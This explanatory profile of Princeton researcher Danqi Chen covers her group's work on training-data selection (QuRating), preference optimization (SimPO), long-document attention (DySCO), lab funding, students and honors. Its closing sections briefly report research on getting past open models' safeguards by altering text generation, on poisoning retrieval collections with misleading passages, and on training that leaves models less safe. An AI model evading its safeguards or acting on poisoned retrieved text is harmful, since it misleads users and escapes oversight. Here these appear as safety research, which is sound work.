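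The researchers collected judgments on 250,000 pairs for each question. To turn them into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If texts A and B have scores s_A and s_B, the probability that the judge prefers B is:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Wettig and colleagues trained a small network, based on the 1.3-billion-parameter Sheared LLaMA model, to assign scores that fit GPT-3.5's judgments. The network could then rate 260 billion tokens of text without further use of GPT-3.5.

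Taking only the highest-rated texts left out too much, so the researchers drew texts at random, with a probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the text's score and a larger τ gives more variety. At their preferred τ of 2, a text that scores two points higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked at each draw. For each method, they selected 30 billion tokens and trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on them.

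| Selection method | Average score on 10 tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | 42.9 |
| Writing style | 45.0 |
| Required expertise | 46.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 46.7 |
| Random, with 50% more text and computation | 46.8 |

Selecting texts for educational value improved results on all ten tasks, by about as much as 50% more training would. Selecting for good writing hardly helped, and the common practice of selecting texts that resemble Wikipedia did worse than selecting at random.

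The saving in computing time is less clear when rating is included. Each training run took the equivalent of 200 hours on one H100, a powerful GPU, so training for 50% longer would have added about 100 hours. Rating the collection took 520 hours, in addition to the GPT-3.5 queries. Rating therefore saves time only if people use the scores for several models or a much larger one. Wettig and colleagues released the scores for others to use, but they had not tested whether the gains would carry over to larger models.

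They also found biases in the ratings. Some texts got high marks for educational value just because they were about schools. In a test on personal and company websites, selecting 10% of all pages for required expertise kept 22% of those by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by people who used the word "mommy" to describe themselves.

### Learning from preferences

After pretraining, developers often use preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favors the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method, compares the model in training with a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. It rewards an answer according to how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the reference model.

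Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) pointed out in *SimPO* that DPO uses a reference model during training, but the trained model writes answers using only its own probabilities. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO had learned to rank correctly, the model still gave the worse answer a higher average probability per token. Yu Meng, who had visited Chen's group as a doctoral student, and Xia led the work equally.

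SimPO uses that average directly as the reward. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes answer y to prompt x, and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, the reward is:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y|x)

Here β is a constant. The formula has no reference model in it, so the computer doesn't need to run one. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If each token has a log probability of −1, a 10-token answer totals −10 and a 20-token answer totals −20, but both average −1 per token.

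For a better answer y_w and a worse one y_l, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − γ )

QuRating uses the same function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The target margin γ is the amount by which the better answer's reward should exceed the other's. If the averages are −0.8 and −1.2 and β is 2.5, the rewards are −2 and −3, a difference of 1. The loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 0.5, so the margin makes training push harder to separate the answers.

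Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods, tuning the settings of each. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and its score corrects for answer length.

| Starting model | DPO win rate | SimPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% |
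| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3% | 44.7% |

Averaging over length was the more important of the two changes. Removing it lowered the first SimPO score to 11.9% and led the model to produce long, repetitive text, while removing the margin lowered the score to 16.8%.

SimPO also beat DPO in all four settings on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, though another method, CPO, narrowly beat SimPO in one. CPO's answers were about 50% longer on average, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. On a third test, MT-Bench, the methods scored almost the same. A language model judged all three tests, so votes from real users are a useful check. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, a SimPO version of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th place. This version also used better preference data than the main experiments, so the improvement may not be due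 entirely to SimPO's loss.

SimPO cut running time by about 20% and memory use by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that a more careful DPO implementation could save as much memory.

Later authors have mostly accepted SimPO's advantage over DPO. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as one of the most popular preference optimization methods. The main reservation is about stability. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training because a model trained without a reference model is freer to drift. Meng and colleagues had raised a similar concern, that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers got worse, though they saw no such collapse with properly tuned settings.

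### Long documents

Chen's recent work returns to the problem she worked on with DrQA, finding the relevant part of a large amount of text, but a current language model can take in a whole book at once. Gao, Wettig, Howard Yen and Chen built ProLong, a model they presented at a 2025 conference, by training Llama 3 8B on another 40 billion tokens. It beat Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's own long-document version, on most long-document tests, with 5% as many tokens in this further training.

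*DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved models' accuracy on long documents without any training. Xi Ye, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and Wuwei Zhang, a master's student, led the work equally, with Chen as last author. The team started with a simple task in which a model must follow a chain of links through a long list. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 57% of these problems at 4,000 tokens but only 19% at 16,000, although it accepts much longer inputs.

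The researchers found that a few of the model's attention heads, called retrieval heads, still ranked the right link near the top at most steps. The model as a whole paid it too little attention. DySCO uses these heads to guide the others. Before the model produces each token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model part of the way and averages the attention that the retrieval heads give to each earlier token.
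2. It selects the tokens that together receive at least 95% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192.
3. It multiplies the weight of the selected tokens by a constant in every attention head, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and runs the whole model.

If the constant is 3, for example, a passage that had 10% of a head's attention gets 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

On the chain task at 16,000 tokens, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 19% to 33%. At 32,000 tokens the score only rose from 1% to 2%, so the method can't help much when the model already fails almost every time. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, it added 6.7 points on LongBench v2, which tests reasoning over real documents, and 3.5 points on questions about whole books. It also added 3.5 points on MRCR, which tests finding the right passage among similar conversations, but that result is weaker evidence than the other two because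 the researchers had used MRCR to choose their settings.

On a shorter version of LongBench v2, using retrieval heads raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2, while using random heads raised it only to 47.0. Each new token takes about 60% more computation, but the total rises by only about 4 to 6% for an 8,000-token answer about a 128,000-token document, because most of the computation goes into processing the document.

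### What the work costs

Most of this research aims to get better models with the computing power available to a university. RoBERTa trained for a day on 1,024 GPUs, or roughly 25,000 GPU-hours. A QuRating training run took 200 GPU-hours on a newer, faster chip, so a machine with eight of them could finish it in about a day. Meng and colleagues timed SimPO on an eight-GPU machine.

These costs are low partly because companies had already paid for the most expensive step, training the original models. The Princeton researchers pruned and retrained Meta's models, collected judgments from OpenAI's and tested DySCO on Alibaba's. Xia and colleagues acknowledged that their pruning method "heavily depends" on openly available models and training text. Chen's group therefore needs others to keep releasing such models.

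## What has she built, and what has she said, as a Princeton professor?

Chen has also worked for some of the companies whose models her group relies on. According to Hulette, she spent seven months visiting Facebook AI Research and the University of Washington before she started at Princeton as an assistant professor in autumn 2019. She has also been a research scientist at Google DeepMind, though she gives no dates.

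She probably became an associate professor between December 2024 and spring 2025. Columbia University's *Lecture Series in AI* (2024) listed her as an assistant professor for her December talk, and the biography for a workshop talk the next spring, *How Data Domains Improve Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), lists her as an associate professor. Such biographies are a rough guide because people forget to update them. Princeton University's department page, for example, has "Associate Professor" at the top and "Assistant Professor" in the text below.

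Chen spent the 2025–26 academic year at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company says that knowledge of how the most advanced AI systems are trained is concentrated in a few top laboratories, and that it plans to publish papers and code often. Princeton's department page listed Chen as on leave in February 2026. She now writes about the year in the past tense and lists Princeton as her current position, so she seems to be back.

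She has not said publicly what she worked on at the company. Her publication list on Princeton's website has 13 papers dated 2026, each with at least one co-author who is or was in her Princeton lab. The list doesn't give affiliations, so it doesn't show whether any of the work began at the company.

### The NLP group and Princeton Language and Intelligence

Chen told Hulette in 2019 that part of Princeton's appeal was that "we are building a new group from scratch". She leads the Princeton NLP Group with Karthik Narasimhan and Sanjeev Arora. Narasimhan, who arrived a year before her, works on programs that learn both by reading and by trial and error. He previously spent a year at OpenAI contributing to the first GPT model (Waters, 2023, *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan, experts in natural language processing, receive NSF CAREER awards*). Arora studies the mathematics of why large language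 models work.

Arora was also the founding director of Princeton Language and Intelligence (PLI), which the university launched in September 2023. Chen is an associate director. In *Princeton Language and Intelligence initiative pushes the boundaries of large AI models*, Fuller-Wright lists PLI's three aims: to understand large AI models better, to help other academic fields use them, and to study their safety, policy and ethics. In 2024, PLI gave seed grants to 14 projects, with teams from fields including neuroscience and English.

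The university also bought 300 Nvidia H100 GPUs. In Princeton University's *AI at Princeton*, Arora explained the purchase by saying that companies kept the details of their best models secret and the fully open models "frankly" weren't very good, so he wanted universities to build better ones in the open.

The cluster is large for a university. If it ran nothing else, it could finish 36 training runs like QuRating's in 24 hours, but researchers across the campus share it. Fuller-Wright expected it to be one of the biggest in academia, and Harvard's Kempner Institute has since announced an expansion to 1,144 GPUs. A later Princeton job notice, *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows*, still lists 300 for Princeton.

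In her Columbia lecture, Chen called Princeton's GPU cluster "in no way comparable to the industry scale", but she values it because it lets academics train models at all. Data Center Dynamics' *Princeton University acquires 300 strong Nvidia H100 GPU cluster* quotes her as saying that it will let them "chart their own course in AI".

### Students and where they went

Six students completed doctorates with Chen between 2024 and 2026, according to Chen's *Lab* page. Narasimhan co-advised one of them, Howard Chen.

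| Graduate | Year | Thesis subject | Current post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zexuan Zhong | 2024 | Models that look up text, and models that run only part of their network for each input | Meta, after xAI |
| Howard Chen | 2025 | How models adapt their memory during long or continuing tasks | Engram |
| Dan Friedman | 2025 | Working out the algorithms inside language models | Apple |
| Tianyu Gao | 2025 | Enabling models to process information at scale | Meta; will join the University of California, San Diego |
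| Mengzhou Xia | 2025 | Getting better open models for the same training cost | OpenAI; will join Carnegie Mellon |
| Alexander Wettig | 2026 | Choosing and preparing training data | Cursor |

All six now work at companies, though Gao and Xia have accepted posts as assistant professors. Of the eight postdoctoral researchers who have left, six are at companies and two are professors: Xi Ye, who co-led DySCO, at the University of Alberta, and Tanya Goyal at Cornell. Yu Meng, the visiting doctoral student who co-led SimPO, is a professor at the University of Virginia.

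The page lists 22 former undergraduates and master's students, 14 of whom went on to doctoral programs. The lab now has two postdoctoral researchers and six doctoral students, one of whom, Howard Yen, is on leave at Anthropic.

Nine companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, have helped fund the lab's research, as have the National Science Foundation and private foundations. Arora has argued that universities can advise society on AI because they are "disinterested parties". With these funders and these career paths, the lab is not wholly separate from the industry, but that is not evidence that the funders have influenced its results.

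### Faculty honors

Chen's own awards page stops at 2023 and leaves out three of her main honors, all from 2022.

The first, in February, was a Sloan Research Fellowship, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gives to promising early-career scientists in the United States and Canada. Chen was one of 118 fellows that year, and each received $75,000 to spend on research over two years, according to Princeton University's *Danqi Chen named 2022 Sloan Research Fellow* (2022).

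In May 2022, Princeton's engineering school gave six assistant professors awards of $50,000 each for early-career research and teaching. Chen received the Lawrence Keyes, Jr./Emerson Electric Co. Faculty Advancement Award. In the nomination, Jennifer Rexford, then head of the computer science department, compared Chen's work to the retrieval systems that had powered the internet's growth twenty years earlier. Princeton University's *Danqi Chen and Karthik Narasimhan recipients of SEAS's Junior Faculty Award* (2022) also records a 2021 grant from the school to build a neural representation of real-world knowledge that many language programs could share.

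In November 2022, Samsung named her one of its five AI Researchers of the Year, a $30,000 award for people under 35 whose work has had a significant impact. Another of the five was Tengyu Ma, her contemporary in the Yao class (Princeton University, *Chen named 2022 Samsung AI Researcher of the Year*, 2022). Princeton's engineering school also commended her teaching in 2020 and 2022.

The largest sum, about $600,000 over five years, came with an NSF CAREER Award in 2023. The NSF gives these awards to early-career faculty who could be role models in research and education. According to Waters, the money supports a project on retrieval-based language models.

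An ordinary language model stores what it learns in its parameters, so correcting an outdated fact can mean retraining it. A retrieval-based model looks things up in a separate collection of text, which its owner can update instead. Chen planned to develop a general way of training retrieval-based models, make them run faster, adapt them quickly to new or private collections, and apply them to practical tasks. She hoped they would cost less to train and run, and that their answers would be easier to trace to a source.

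The separate collection of text that a retrieval system searches is also vulnerable to tampering. In a 2023 paper, Zhong, Chen and colleagues attacked retrieval systems by planting misleading passages in that text. Chen also co-wrote a 2026 paper that develops a defense.

Chen lists no award after 2023, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, chose her as a keynote speaker in 2025.

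### What she has said about understanding

In 2019, Chen told Hulette that two words summed up her research, simplicity and practicality. She wanted her results to be "useful and viable in real applications" and "not just a demonstration of nice ideas".

In the same profile, she said that computers were "still very far away" from representing all the kinds of knowledge (facts, concepts and procedures) that understanding requires. To understand a novel, she said, a system would have to see the imaginary world inside it. She also said that people were good at logical reasoning and the subtleties of language, while machines were good at processing huge amounts of data.

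That division has not lasted. In 2019 Chen listed logical reasoning on the human side, but by 2025 she had co-authored Goedel-Prover, an open model that does a very strict form of it, writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A second version, trained to correct its own mistakes, followed in 2026.

### The case for training models at a university

Chen's later talks have mostly been about whether university researchers can still contribute when companies train the largest models. Lobjanidze (2024), in *Training Language Models*, reported that she gave two answers in the Columbia lecture. One was that academics can evaluate the large models by building tests that show what they can and cannot do, whether or not the developer has released them.

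The other was to train smaller models, of perhaps two or three billion parameters. Chen argued that researchers would find better methods "only if we can actually engage with the model training". She thought pretraining was especially hard to study because its data is messy, and said that most developers still filtered that data with hand-written rules or by its similarity to sources such as Wikipedia. The later stages of training cost much less, so a university can more easily afford them.

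She made her fullest case for academic research on language models in her 2025 ICLR keynote in Singapore, "Training Language Models in Academia: Challenge or Calling?" In the abstract (ICLR, *Training Language Models in Academia*), she conceded that academics lack computing power, infrastructure and companies' private data, and that these barriers are growing, but she still believed that academia "has an essential role to play". She named three areas for it: small but capable models, better training data, and improved post-training (the stages after pretraining) for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Kapoor (2025), in *My experience at ICLR 2025*, took from the talk that tight budgets can lead to new ideas.

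Her group's results support part of this. QuRating's findings about data selection came from comparing several models that differed only in their training text, so nobody could have learned the same thing by testing a finished commercial model. In a talk recorded in the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute*, Chen argued that researchers are still in the early stages of understanding pretraining data. She presented QuRating and two other methods from her group. WebOrganizer sorts web pages into categories, so that developers can adjust how much of each goes into training. MeCo trains the model on each text together with information about it, such as its source, which speeds up training and makes the finished model easier to steer.

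The argument is weakest on scale, because a finding from a model with one billion parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger, and a university usually can't afford to check. A company can run both the small experiments and the large one. A university's contribution is to publish its work. Chen said that her lab aimed to release its models and data for other researchers, and she called for new kinds of collaboration with industry. Her move to Thinking Machines Lab a few months later was consistent with that call, though she hasn't publicly linked the two.

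### AI safety

Chen has no recorded position on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or how governments should regulate it. PLI studies safety and policy, but it has many members, and its aims are not necessarily hers. The evidence about Chen herself is in papers she co-wrote.

The broadest is *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of unsolved problems in making language models safe. Usman Anwar is the first author, and Chen is 30th of 38. Her authorship shows that she took part and was willing to be associated with the survey's overall message that these problems are serious and open, but it doesn't show which passages she worked on or whether she agrees with every claim.

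Her group's technical papers are better evidence of her interests, because she was closer to the work. Yangsibo Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that people could get around the safeguards of open models by changing how the model generates text. This is a drawback of open release, which her lab depends on, and it does not appear in the reports or in the abstracts of her talks on academic research. She also co-authored SORRY-Bench (2025), which tests whether models refuse unsafe requests.

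A third paper, *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025) by Noam Razin, Chen and others, found a problem in DPO, which trains a model to widen the gap in log probability between a better answer and a worse one. Suppose the better answer starts at −10 and the worse one at −11, and training moves them to −14 and −20. The gap has grown from 1 to 6, so the loss has fallen, but both answers are now less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers. If some of those are harmful, training meant to make the model safer can make it less safe. Meng, Xia and Chen had noted a similar risk in SimPO.

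Chen wrote two other papers, closer to policy, with Peter Henderson, who co-advises one of her doctoral students. Luxi He was the first author of both. The first, from 2025, recommends that companies apply the principle of least privilege to models that take speech as input, giving each model only the access it needs for its task. The second, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, takes methods that lawyers use to interpret statutes and applies them to AI, where written rules can be just as ambiguous.
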